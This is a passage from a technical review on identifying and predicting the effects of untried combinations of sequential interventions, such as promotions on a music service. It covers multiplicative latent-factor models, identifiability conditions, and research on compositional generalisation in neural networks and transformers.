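The two versions of A make different predictions once we add B, which multiplies the components by 0.5 and 3. The first version gives 9 hours and the second gives 1.5 + 15 = 16.5. For any version that fits the equation, the joint outcome is 4 + 5a₂. If multipliers can't be negative, a₂ can be anything from 0 to 4, so the joint outcome can be anything from 4 to 24 hours. More weeks of data on this user won't narrow that range if the two contributions stay in the same proportion.

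A second user, whose components contribute 1 and 4 hours, can settle the matter.

| | Contributions | A = (2, 1) | A = (1, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 and 2 | 8 | 8 |
| User 2 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 11 |

If user 2 listens for 6 hours under A, then a₁ + 4a₂ = 6. Together with the first equation, this gives a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. We can find B's multipliers in the same way, from the same two users or from two others. We can then identify user 1's outcome under both actions, although nobody has received both.

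The ratio between the second user's two contributions has to differ clearly from the first user's. A user with contributions of 6 and 4 would listen for 16 hours under either version. A user with contributions of 3 and 2.2 could distinguish the versions in principle, because they give 8.2 and 8.5 hours. But if we measured 8.3 instead of the true 8.2, we would get a₂ = 1.5 and predict a joint outcome of 11.5 for user 1 instead of 9. With the user whose contributions are 1 and 4, the same measurement error would raise the prediction only to 9.15.

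A service that can choose who receives A should therefore look for users about whom the remaining versions disagree. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) recommends a similar approach for problems such as predicting the properties of materials whose elements were never measured together: choose measurements that distinguish between the possibilities the data leave open, instead of measuring where a fitted model is least certain.

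### The identification theorem

The theorem of Yu and colleagues generalises this example. It assumes that the product formula holds, that we know the functions φ, and that we know each unit's expected outcome given its past. Every β and every multiplier is then identifiable under conditions on four things:

- a burn-in period, in which each unit receives no actions
- the number of units that receive each action
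- the gap between one new action and the next
- the variety of the units and their pasts

#### The burn-in period

During burn-in, every ψ equals 1, so each step gives one linear equation for the unit's β's. Suppose user 1 has φ = (1, 1) and an expected outcome of 5 in one week, and φ = (2, 1) and an expected outcome of 8 in another. Then β₁ + β₂ = 5 and 2β₁ + β₂ = 8, so β = (3, 2). If φ had been (1, 1) every week, we would know only that the β's add up to 5.

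In general, solving for r unknown β's requires r independent equations, so the matrix of φ's must have rank r. The paper requires at least r steps of burn-in, but in its equations the first step serves only as the past for the second, so the burn-in must last at least r + 1 steps.

#### Solving for the multipliers

Suppose several units receive action A at the same step and the earlier actions, if any, have known multipliers. For unit i, let m_il be the contribution of component l just before A takes effect. It is φβ times the multipliers of the earlier actions. The unit's expected outcome under A is

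y_i = m_i1 a₁ + m_i2 a₂ + … + m_ir a_r.

The unknowns a₁, …, a_r are the same for all units. With at least r units, we can stack the m's into a matrix M with one row per unit. The equations have a unique solution exactly when M has rank r. In the two-user example, M has rows (3, 2) and (1, 4).

This gives the multipliers for the step at which A happens. We find them for each later step by writing the same equations with the next outcomes and the updated φ's. An action with k unknown values per component requires k measurements, so the units that receive it must stay at baseline for the next k − 1 steps. Yu and colleagues state the condition with one fewer step, but their proof uses three measurements for the exponential profile, which has three unknowns, and their simulations leave at least two baseline steps after each action.

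The gap is necessary because a new action that arrives too soon would mix its unknown multipliers with those of the first. Once we know an action's profile, we can divide out its effect. The proof uses this to work through the actions in the order they first appear. For example, users who have already received A can help identify C, as long as A's profile was identifiable first.

A service can therefore add actions as it invents them, and users don't have to start at the same time. With four actions, r = 5 and the exponential profile, the actions have 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 unknowns, and each user adds five β's. In theory, five suitable users per action are enough.

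The analyst also has to choose r. A larger value requires a longer burn-in and more units per action. In simulations where the true value was 5, Yu and colleagues found that r = 3 gave slightly higher errors, while r = 10 made the results much more variable unless they added a penalty.

None of these conditions tests the product rule. If A and B together had an extra effect on component 1, it would never appear in data where nobody received both, like c in the first listening example.

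### A correction to the rank condition

Yu and colleagues' rank condition for the units that receive an action uses φ alone, not φβ. In the proof, they use the matrix of φ's to solve for a single list of coefficients after the action, then divide by the coefficients before it. This would be correct if all the units in the group had the same coefficients, but the model allows each unit to have its own.

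Suppose one user has φ = (1, 2) and β = (2, 1), and another has φ = (2, 1) and β = (1, 2). The matrix of φ's has rank two, so the paper's condition holds. But both users have contributions of 2 and 2, so each user's outcome under A is 2a₁ + 2a₂, and we can't find a₁ and a₂ separately.

The condition can also fail even though the multipliers are identifiable. In the earlier example, both users could have φ = (1, 1), with β = (3, 2) for one and (1, 4) for the other. The matrix of φ's then has rank one, but the two users still determine A's multipliers.

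Replacing φ with the full contribution, as in the matrix M, fixes the problem. An analyst can check the corrected condition, because the burn-in period identifies the β's and the earlier steps of the proof identify the multipliers of previous actions. Exact failures like the one in the first example are probably rare in a varied group of users, but near failures may be more common, and they make the estimates imprecise.

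The multipliers must also be nonzero, as the paper requires. If A multiplied a component by zero, that component would contribute nothing afterwards, so we couldn't learn a later action's effect on it from users who had received A.

### Noise in the unit coefficients

The theorem assumes that each user's expected outcome is known, but a service sees only one noisy outcome per user per week. Enrolling more users improves the estimates of the multipliers, which all users share, but adds no observations of user 1. The estimates of that user's β's therefore stay noisy unless the burn-in is longer.

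Suppose weekly listening has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and user 1 has a 10-week burn-in. In five of the weeks φ = (1, 1), and in the other five φ = (2, 1). Let y₁ and y₂ be the average outcomes in the two sets of weeks. Our estimates are β₁ = y₂ − y₁ and β₂ = 2y₁ − y₂.

For a new week with φ = (1, 1), the baseline prediction is β₁ + β₂ = y₁, with a standard error of 0.45 hours. A and B together multiply the components by 1 and 3, so the prediction for the combination is β₁ + 3β₂ = 5y₁ − 2y₂. Its standard error is 2.4 hours, even if we know the multipliers exactly. A burn-in long enough to predict ordinary behaviour well may therefore be much too short to predict the effects of a combination.

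Yu and colleagues reduce this noise by treating the β's as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, which pulls the estimates towards zero. This makes individual estimates more stable but biases them for unusual users.

Errors can also build up from one action to the next. If we use people who have received A to learn about C, an error in A's multipliers affects our estimates for C. In the additive model for sequences, Agarwal and colleagues find that the error of their estimator can grow as k^T, where k here is the rank and T the number of steps. They limit this growth by assuming that only the current action and a fixed number of recent ones affect the outcome. The product model doesn't make this assumption, because it allows actions to have lasting effects.

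### Learning φ from data

In practice, the functions φ are unknown. Yu and colleagues learn them with a recurrent network in a method called the Compositional Sequential Intervention Variational Autoencoder (CSI-VAE). The network could learn φ from the burn-in period alone and then stay fixed, but they trained everything together because this gave modestly better predictions.

But the burn-in data don't determine φ, because we can always mix the components without changing the baseline predictions. For example, we can replace φ₁ and φ₂ with φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₂, and replace β₁ and β₂ with β₁ and β₂ − β₁. The sum of the products is the same for every user and every past:

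(φ₁ + φ₂)β₁ + φ₂(β₂ − β₁) = φ₁β₁ + φ₂β₂.

The two descriptions stop being equivalent once actions multiply the components. For example, we can fit A and B separately under each description for the two users from before, who both have φ = (1, 1).

| | Original components | Mixed components |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, user 1 | 3 and 2 | 6 and −1 |
| Contributions, user 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Multipliers of A | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
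| Multipliers of B | 0.5 and 3 | 1.75 and 3 |
| Outcomes under A, users 1 and 2 | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |
| Outcomes under B, users 1 and 2 | 7.5 and 12.5 | 7.5 and 12.5 |
| A and B together, user 1 | 9 | 12.75 |

Both descriptions fit all the baseline and single-action data, but one predicts 9 hours for the combination and the other predicts 12.75. The assumption that actions multiply components depends on which components we mean, just as the assumption of no interaction depends on the scale.

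Data on A from users with other pasts can help to choose between the descriptions. If user 1 received A in a week with φ = (2, 1), the original components would give 14 hours and the mixed ones 12.5. So a large and varied dataset may well be enough. But r units per action are enough only when φ is known, and the theorem doesn't cover networks that have to learn φ.

A learned φ also has to work for pasts that occur only under the new combination. If A and B together raise listening far above any level in the training data, the network has to calculate φ from outcomes it wasn't trained on. The product rule doesn't help, because it applies only after the network has calculated φ.

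### Order

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so order can matter in the product model in only two ways. One is through elapsed time. Suppose a single component contributes 10 hours, A has the exponential profile from before (2, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3 and so on, down to 1.2), B always multiplies by 1.5, and φ does not change.

If the user receives A in week 1 and B in week 3, the prediction for week 4 is 10 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 19.5 hours. If the user receives B first and A second, it is 10 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 24 hours, because less time has passed since A. As the weeks go by, both predictions approach 18 hours.

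Order can also matter through the recorded past. If A changes listening before B arrives, φ may differ from what it would have been if B had come first. But this requires A's effect to appear in the record. Suppose an explanatory message has no effect on listening by itself but makes users respond more strongly to a later offer. The model cannot represent this, because φ depends on outcomes and characteristics, not on the actions themselves.

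Without such an assumption, we need data on both orders. *Order-Sensitive Sequential Interventions on Ideal Lattices* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky, 2026) proves that the difference between doing A then B and doing B then A is not identifiable if one of the two orders never occurs, even with unlimited data on the other. The paper deals with actions that have prerequisites, such as lessons that build on one another, but the argument is the same when any order is allowed.

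An analyst who suspects that order matters only slightly can bound the error from ignoring it. Any ordering of actions can be turned into any other by swapping neighbours. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky considers an additive model in which each step's value may depend on the actions already taken, and shows that if no such swap changes the outcome by more than ε, reordering L actions changes it by at most ε × L(L − 1)/2. If a swap changes weekly listening by at most half an hour, the limit is 3 hours for four actions and 22.5 hours for ten.

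Limited evidence suggests that order matters in practice. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky analysed a public log of review processes and compared cases in which the same two reviews arrived in opposite orders. Each case scored 1 if it was eventually accepted and 0 otherwise, minus 0.02 for each day it still had to run. The 95% interval for the effect of order excluded zero in three of six comparisons. But each comparison had only 22 to 24 cases that received both reviews, the comparisons overlapped, and nobody had randomised the order.

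An extension of Agarwal and colleagues' additive model allows order effects between actions close together in time by treating each run of h consecutive actions as a single action with its own effect. With five options and 20 steps, the number of donor groups rises from 100 to 500 for runs of two and to 2,500 for runs of three. The extension can't predict the effect of A followed immediately by B unless some donors received that pair, so it can't extrapolate to untried combinations within a run, which are the only combinations where it allows interactions.

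### Repeated and simultaneous actions

In the product model, each non-baseline label can occur only once per unit, so a second five-dollar credit gets a new label. If every credit doubled the same component, ten credits would multiply it by 1,024.

The new label has its own unknown multipliers, which the model doesn't link to those of the first credit. To predict the effect of a second credit, the service needs at least r users who have received one, followed by a gap. If nobody has received a third credit, the model can't predict its effect, however much data there is on the first two.

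By contrast, in the version of Agarwal and colleagues' additive model where effects depend only on elapsed time, a repeated action keeps its label and adds the same amount each time. We can then predict the effect of a third credit from data on the first, but the prediction will be too high if users get used to credits. As a compromise, we could assume that each repetition has a fixed fraction of the previous one's effect, but that would be a further structural assumption.

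The product model also allows only one action per step. If the service sends a message and a credit in the same week, the pair needs its own label, and data on messages alone and credits alone don't identify the pair's multipliers. Yu and colleagues suggest combining their model with the interventional factor model for such cases, but leave this to future work.

### Changes over calendar time

In the product model, a multiplier depends on how long ago an action happened, not on the date. The β's don't change with the date either. If a podcast promotion works better in December than in July for reasons that don't show up in a user's past, the model can't represent the difference.

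Drift can also distort the estimates. Suppose all users complete their burn-in during the autumn and receive A in December, when everyone listens 1.5 times as much as usual. If A doubles a component, the equations give a multiplier of 3 instead of 2. The service could detect this by keeping some users at baseline in December, because their listening would also rise by half.

Yu and colleagues point out that allowing for drift would require a fourth number in each product, one that depends on the date. They leave this to future work too. A group of users who stay at baseline could help estimate that number for past dates. For a future date, we would also need an assumption about how the number changes.

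Some more recent models make such assumptions, but for simpler sets of actions. *From Control to Treatment* (2026) keeps each unit's hidden components fixed and lets the numbers they multiply vary over time, in different ways with and without treatment. *Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* (2025) also models how these numbers evolve, to forecast outcomes beyond the end of the data. Both consider a single treatment that is on or off, so neither covers how several treatments would combine.

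The additive model of Agarwal and colleagues handles several actions, and one version allows for drift by giving each action a separate effect at every date. That version requires donors who first received each action at each date. It can therefore describe how a promotion's effect changed between July and December, but it can't predict the effect next March.

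## Why generic sequence models fail on new combinations, and when they succeed

Yu and colleagues gave the product model a rule for predicting untried combinations, but a recurrent network or transformer has no such rule. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error on the training regimes, and its predictions for other regimes don't affect that error. In the first listening example, the value of c therefore depends on the network's implicit bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to pick one of the many functions that fit the data equally well.

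### A preference for low-order functions

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this bias for yes/no inputs coded as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, as in the interaction expansion. They prove that several simple kinds of network, trained by gradient descent, approach the "min-degree interpolator". Among all functions that fit the data, this one puts the least weight on the highest-order products, then the least on the next-highest, and so on.

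In the listening example, the min-degree interpolator has no product term, so c is 0 and the prediction for A with B is 40 minutes. A network with this bias makes the same prediction as an analyst who assumes that effects add, even though nobody chose that assumption. In the three-action example with all pairs tried, the network predicts 19 minutes for the triple, as the pair model does.

The bias also produces predictions in cases where, by the linear-combination test, the data don't determine an answer. If action A never occurs in training, the min-degree interpolator leaves it out and so predicts that A has no effect. If A and B always occur together and jointly add 30 minutes, it assigns 15 minutes to each, even if A adds 10 and B adds 20.

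An example by Abbe and colleagues shows how the lowest-order function can be wrong. Three voters vote yes (+1) or no (−1), and the network has to learn the majority, which is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The training data contain no cases in which voters 1 and 2 both vote no. The min-degree interpolator is then

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

The two formulas agree on all the training data but differ when voters 1 and 2 both vote no. The majority is then −1 however voter 3 votes, but the second formula gives −1 + 2x₃. If voter 3 votes yes, this equals +1, a yes majority, although only one of the three voted yes.

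The proofs cover networks in which only the last layer is trained, and two kinds of linear network. For transformers, the evidence is experimental and comes mainly from encoder-only models, where every position can use information from every other. Many sequence models use a causal mask, which limits each position to what came before it. Abbe and colleagues found that the bias toward adding effects could persist or fade with a causal mask, or when the function depended on many inputs. Very large learning rates weakened it. So we can't assume that a given sequence model will have this bias.

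### Adding up what occurred together

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses kernel models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models under certain conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, which for regimes would be the number of actions with the same setting.

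They prove that the prediction for a new input is then a sum of values, one for each component and one for each group of components that occurred together in training. For a new pair, A and B, the model can only add a value for A to a value for B. For a new triple, it can also add values for any pairs within it that occurred in training. This resembles the earlier limit on interactions, except that the training data determine which interactions the model can use.

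Kernel models of this kind therefore can't solve some tasks. One such task is to learn which items belong to the same group, and to infer that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C. Whether A is a match depends entirely on the other item, so adding a value for A to a value for C can't give the right answer in general. The models can fit any training data on this task, but they can't generalise to new pairs.

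#### Memorization leak

Even when effects do add, these models can get the size of a joint effect wrong. Part of the model's internal representation responds to single components, and part responds to exact combinations. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, and these usually draw on both parts. The part for exact combinations helps fit the training data but contributes nothing to the prediction for a new combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

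To calculate the leak in the listening example, let s be the share of the representation that responds to each action's setting, which leaves 1 − 2s for exact pairs. If the model also fits a constant freely, it predicts 20 + 40s/(3 − 4s) for A with B.

| Share for each action | Share for exact pairs | Predicted minutes for A with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40.0 |
| 45% | 10% | 35.0 |
| 40% | 20% | 31.4 |
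| 30% | 40% | 26.7 |
| 0% | 100% | 20.0 |

All five models reproduce the known averages of 10, 20 and 30 exactly. The last one has only memorised them, and for anything new it predicts their mean of 20, which is less than B achieves alone. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that untrained networks with a common type of unit (the ReLU) approach this extreme as they get deeper, so a kernel model built on a very deep one would hardly generalise.

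More varied data reduce the leak. In one of their tasks, each of two components has a hidden value and the target is the sum of the two values. The training set contains every pair in which at least one component has a value from a chosen list of p values. If the values average zero, both overall and within the list, the model's predictions for new pairs equal the true sum multiplied by

ps/(1 + (p − 2)s).

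With s = 0.4, the model predicts 67% of the true sum when p is 1, 86% when p is 3 and 91% when p is 5. These percentages are the same whether the new pairs lie inside or outside the range of the training values.

Lippl and Stachenfeld point out that their analysis applies to any finite number of inputs, while the earlier analysis by Abbe and colleagues applies in the limit of infinitely many. So the two results don't necessarily conflict, although the earlier one would give exactly 40 minutes in the listening example.

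#### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on a task that it could solve in principle. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context determines which of two features gives the right answer. The training data include every pairing of a context with a feature, so a solution exists. But in the hardest version, the context alone predicts the answer for two-thirds of the training data. Some models relied on this shortcut, memorised the remaining examples and got every new case wrong, while others got every new case right. Whether a model succeeded depended on the network's depth and type of unit.

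Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained full-sized image networks, including vision transformers, on similar tasks with pairs of pictures. Adding up values assigned to the combinations in the training data predicted the networks' outputs well. The networks underestimated sums for new pairs, but by less when the training set was more varied. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. So the theory describes the direction of these errors fairly well, but it doesn't bound their size, and Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test it on large language models.

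### Separate inputs that the network mixes again

Giving the network each action as a separate input is not necessarily enough for it to handle new combinations. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, using a simple task in which a network receives x and y coordinates through separate inputs and has to draw a blurry spot at that position. The training positions formed a square ring, so the network was trained on every value of x and y, but on none of the combinations in the middle.

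When asked for one spot in the middle, the networks drew several spots, because they overlaid training images with the right x on training images with the right y. This resembles predicting the outcome of A with B by averaging the outcomes of its nearest neighbours, the rule that predicted 25 minutes in the earlier example. The result was similar for several ways of encoding the coordinates and for two types of network.

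Liang and colleagues then examined the networks layer by layer. The coordinates were separate at the input, but later layers mixed them, and the distortion was especially strong in the untrained middle region. Nothing in the training data penalised this. The networks generalised well from little data when the team forced them to represent each coordinate directly in pixel space, either by changing the architecture or by carefully choosing the training data.

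*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) derives sufficient conditions for a model to generalise to new combinations. The conditions apply to outcomes of the form C(φ₁(x₁), …, φₙ(xₙ)), where each φ processes one part of the input and C combines the results. For example, in a picture of two sprites (small graphic shapes), each φ could draw one sprite and C could place both drawings in the picture. The training data must cover every setting of each part, but need not cover every combination.

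However, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) note in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* that the learner has to know C exactly. This may be reasonable for pictures, since we know how one object covers another. But in the listening example, we don't know whether C is adding, multiplying or something else.

### The product model against generic networks

Yu and colleagues used two simulators to compare their product model with recurrent networks and a transformer. The first simulated 50,000 units for 20 steps each, including a 10-step burn-in. The second simulated 3,000 units for 35 steps each, including a 25-step burn-in, and took its baseline behaviour from a model of 6,000 Spotify listening sessions. Its outcome was the running count of a user's skip responses, and its actions were artificial changes in how often a user got tracks of various types.

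Each simulator had four actions besides the baseline. In the test, a unit received an action it had not received before, followed by four steps at baseline, and the models predicted all five outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error for the first and last outcomes, averaged over five runs.

| Model | First simulator, step 1 | First simulator, step 5 | Spotify-based, step 1 | Spotify-based, step 5 |
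|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 36.5 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Variant with free combination of the three numbers | 97.8 | 135.0 | 253.9 | 302.8 |
| Variant with free summary of the actions | 138.8 | 125.6 | 757.9 | 634.7 |
| GRU, no actions | 229.7 | 188.4 | 215.4 | 117.1 |
| GRU, latest action only | 230.8 | 184.9 | 223.6 | 126.4 |
| GRU, all actions | 93.7 | 132.3 | 154.2 | 127.6 |
| LSTM, all actions | 114.7 | 137.2 | 130.4 | 85.9 |
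| Transformer, all actions | 111.7 | 87.9 | 133.4 | 158.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the product model and the three generic models that received the full record of actions. On the first step, the generic models' errors were about 2.6 to 3.1 times as large as the product model's in the first simulator and 1.9 to 2.3 times as large in the second.

The first simulator generated outcomes with the product model's own formula, and it arranged the burn-in and the gaps between actions to suit the identification theorem. The product model was also given the true number of components. So the first two columns show how much a correct assumption helps, but they give no evidence that real effects multiply.

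The Spotify-based simulator is a somewhat harder test because the product model's formula is only approximately right for it. The simulator draws the actions' multipliers in a similar way but passes the result through a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities for the next type of track. The product model still did best at every step, but by the fifth step the LSTM's error was only 8% higher. The action may have mattered less by then, because even the GRU with no information about actions improved from 215.4 to 117.1. At that step, this GRU also beat the GRU and the transformer that had the full record.

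#### Half the structure

Each of the two variants removes one part of the product model. The first keeps the three numbers per component (for the past, the unit and the actions) but combines them with a free network instead of multiplying them. The second still multiplies the three numbers but replaces the product over actions with a free network that processes the whole sequence.

In the first simulator, the variants did about as well as the generic models or somewhat worse. On the Spotify-based data, both did much worse than every generic model, and the second variant's first-step error was 11 times the full product model's. Yu and colleagues conclude that identifiability and the rule for combining actions are both critical. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the variants did so much worse than an ordinary LSTM, which has neither. The variants may also have been hard to train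 on 3,000 units. Whatever the cause, adding only some of a structure to a network does not reliably improve its predictions.

#### More data

The product model was also compared with the GRU that received all the actions as the amount of training data increased. It stayed well ahead in both simulators, so Yu and colleagues conclude that more data alone can't enable a generic model to solve the problem.

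The experiment supports a narrower claim, because only 5,000 training units were available for the Spotify-based simulator, up from 3,000, and larger datasets might have closed the gap. The paper also doesn't report withholding any combination of actions from all units. Four actions give only 24 ordered triples, so the generic models may well have trained on most of the relevant orders, though not with the same timing. If so, the training data contained some of the information they needed, and more data could in principle have helped.

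All the models used a learning rate of 0.01, which is higher than usual for transformers, so a tuned transformer might have done better.

### Proofs for limited architectures

Generic architectures can be guaranteed to generalize to new combinations if we restrict them enough. Ahuja and Mansouri prove this for several architectures, including transformers and recurrent networks. They assume unlimited data and a true function that belongs to the same restricted class as the model.

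Their simplest case is the deep set, a network that applies the same function ψ to each item in a sequence, adds the results and passes the total through an output layer. Suppose the true function has the same form, with φ in place of ψ. If the model fits the training data perfectly, then

σ(A[ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(x_T)]) = σ(B[φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_T)]),

where σ is a known, invertible function and A and B are matrices. The argument then takes three steps:

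1. Because σ is invertible, we can remove it from both sides, which leaves two equal sums.
2. If we change one item slightly and hold the others fixed, both sums must change by the same amount. So Aψ(x) and Bφ(x) can differ only by a constant.
3. The sums themselves are equal, so this constant must be zero. The model then agrees with the truth on every sequence, including new combinations and longer sequences.

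The training data must include every possible value of each item, but not every combination. This works because the items' contributions add up on a known scale, which is another version of the assumption that effects add. Step 2 requires items that vary continuously, but Ahuja and Mansouri extend several of their results to discrete items.

A transformer compares items with one another, so it can represent interactions between two items. But it requires more coverage, because the guarantee holds only if every pair of values occurs at every pair of positions in the training data. A transformer could then predict a new triple from known pairs, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a new pair. The theorem also doesn't apply to softmax attention, the standard way for a transformer to weigh items.

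For recurrent networks, the theorem requires the input, hidden state and output to have the same number of dimensions. A network that predicts a single outcome, such as minutes of listening, would qualify only if its input and hidden state were also single numbers. Practical networks are much larger. Ahuja and Mansouri point out that a flexible enough network can equal the true function f on the training data and f + c everywhere else, which is the same difficulty as in the listening example.

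They trained each architecture on sequences of ten items whose total stayed near the middle of its range, then tested it on sequences with more extreme totals. The squared errors were tiny, between 0.08 and 5.92 millionths. But the outcomes came from random networks of the same architecture, just as the outcomes in Yu and colleagues' first simulator came from the product model. Both experiments show that a model does well when its assumptions match how the data were generated.

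### What scale can do, and the coverage it requires

Large networks sometimes generalise even though these guarantees don't cover them. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks on tasks made from a fixed set of modules. In their main setup, each module is a weight matrix, and each task transforms an input using the sum of a few modules' matrices. The network receives the input and a description of the task. For our purposes, a module is like an action, a task like a regime, and the input like a unit's characteristics.

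When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the networks explained at least 95% of the variance on new combinations. This held for six ways of describing the task, including language and a few examples. Networks did better when they were larger or trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks needed to pass 95% grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and it grew even more slowly for transformers.

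Redhardt and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. To memorise all the tasks, a network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of modules. They prove that a network can combine the modules correctly with a number of units that grows only linearly. If training favours simple solutions, the correct solution's advantage grows with the number of modules, but they have not proved that training always finds it.

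#### Connected combinations

Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well enough. Every module must occur, and the modules must be connected, so that no group occurs only in isolation from the others. For example, a service might combine actions A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never mix the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different sets of modules can then produce identical training data, so no amount of scale would determine the outcome of A with D. Trying C with D would connect the groups.

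The original listening example fails this condition because A and B each occurred only alone. Adding their separate effects would give a prediction for the combination, but that requires a stronger assumption than the one behind these tasks. In these tasks, the modules' contributions add up before a nonlinear step, not in the outcome.

Uneven data did less harm than we might expect. A few very common modules caused no problem, but a few very rare ones lowered performance noticeably. A network can memorise the handful of tasks that contain a rare module without learning what the module does in general.

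When a network generalised well, a simple linear calculation could recover the list of modules from its internal activity. In networks that failed, the deeper layers had lost this information even when the input supplied it directly. This agrees with what Liang and colleagues found in the spot-drawing task.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues (2025) separated the amount of data from its variety in experiments on images. Generalisation to new combinations improved with more varied data, but not with more data alone. Networks trained on more combinations of concepts learned representations in which the concepts' contributions add together. Uselis and colleagues prove that this structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. DINO and CLIP, two widely used pretrained image models, did better than chance but were far from perfect.

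#### Substitution

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), first titled *The coverage principle*, defines coverage in a way that doesn't depend on the model. Two fragments of an input count as equivalent if they produce the same result in at least k contexts in the training data. A new input is covered if swapping equivalent fragments can turn it into a training input.

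For example, suppose messages M and N gave the same results when combined with each of three promotions. If the service has also tried a fourth promotion with M, we can predict its result with N by substitution. If it hasn't tried the fourth promotion with either message, we can't use substitution to predict the result.

Chang and colleagues regard pattern matching as possible only within this coverage, so anything beyond it requires some other mechanism. An algorithm can check a dataset's coverage before anyone trains a model. Predictions based on coverage held across the architectures and model sizes the team tried, and also explained failures on inputs that would count as familiar under a standard random split. But substituting one message for another assumes that the two will keep behaving alike, and messages M and N might behave alike with three promotions and differently with the fourth.

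### Recent tests on transformers

A transformer can appear to handle new combinations when it has been trained on equivalent ones. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences. In one dataset, each function replaced every letter with another according to a fixed random table, so different sequences almost always had different overall effects. Transformers trained only on final results got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six functions.

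The team then added steps that do nothing, and accuracy on new sequences became nearly perfect. With these idle steps, many sequences differ only in timing and have the same effect, such as (A, 0, B) and (0, A, B), where 0 is an idle step. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test sequence is not really new. Records from a music service are also full of baseline steps, so a random split of users could inflate accuracy in the same way wherever timing matters little.

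Sequences can also be equivalent in less obvious ways. In a second dataset, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing these steps in reverse order. Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences whose results matched on at least a certain share of inputs, then varied whether the training and test sets had groups in common.

| Share of inputs on which results must match | Accuracy with no groups in common | Accuracy with all groups in common |
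|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

In the last row, accuracy is 84% on test sequences that look new, but many of them agree with training sequences on a large share of inputs. When the team removed even weak matches, accuracy fell to 4%.

#### Recording the intermediate results

Transformers that learned to output the result after each function did far better. They were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, because each step applied a familiar function to a new string. A service can similarly record outcomes after every action and predict one step at a time.

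The parallel is limited because the intermediate string contains everything the next function needs, while a user's recorded listening may not contain everything needed to predict the effect of the next action. In the earlier example, the message affects only the response to a later offer, so the listening recorded before that offer doesn't show the message's effect.

Even the step-by-step models depended on what the training data covered. They became less accurate as the positions of functions in the test sequences differed more from those in training, and they did well on sequences of a new length only when that length was close to the training length. On the random-table functions, changing which functions were adjacent had little effect, except in the most extreme cases.

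Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model, showed the same dependence on equivalent sequences. A related experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Fine-tuning helped substantially when the training set included other programs for the same function, but only minimally when it included none. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, which also usually write out intermediate steps, so these results are only weak evidence of how the leading models would do on the same tasks.

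Generic networks seem to do much worse on the string tasks than on those of Redhardt and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. Redhardt and colleagues add up modules before a single nonlinear step, which suits a network that tends towards low-order functions. The string tasks apply one random table after another, so the network can reuse almost nothing from one sequence in the next. Most real actions probably fall somewhere between the two.

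#### Choosing which combinations to try

A service that plans to use a generic model can choose regimes that give good coverage. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) studies robots that follow multi-part instructions and reports that training on every individual part was not enough when there were few training tasks. Covering every pair of parts could support strong performance on new tasks, without covering every full combination. When the number of demonstrations was limited, using them on a small set of tasks that covered all pairs worked better than spreading them over all the tasks.

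Suppose a service has three steps with five options each, giving 125 regimes. A well-chosen set of 25 regimes contains every pair of options at every pair of steps exactly once. These 25 regimes can determine all 13 coefficients of a model with single effects, but not the 61 coefficients of a model that also allows any pair interaction. Each pair occurs with only one option at the remaining step, so its interaction is aliased with other effects. If a generic model trained on this design predicts well, the interactions must be weak or the model's implicit bias must happen to suit them.

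The various kinds of coverage have different consequences for a pair of actions that nobody has received together.

| Basis for the prediction | Coverage required | Can it cover A with B if nobody received both? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep set (Ahuja and Mansouri) | Every value of each item | Yes, because contributions add on a known scale |
| Limited transformer (Ahuja and Mansouri) | Every pair of values at every pair of positions | No |
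| Large feedforward network (Redhardt and colleagues) | Every module, with all modules connected | Possibly, if a chain such as A with C and C with B links them |
| Substitution (Chang and colleagues) | Swaps between fragments that gave the same results in training | Only if an equivalent of A was tried with B, or an equivalent of B with A |
| Robot tasks | Every pair of parts | No |

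## Hidden representations in which effects add

The additive representations that Uselis and colleagues found in image networks suggest another structural assumption. Several methods are built on the idea that actions have simple effects on a few hidden variables, which produce the measurements in some complicated way. Effects that interact in the measurements may then add in the hidden variables.

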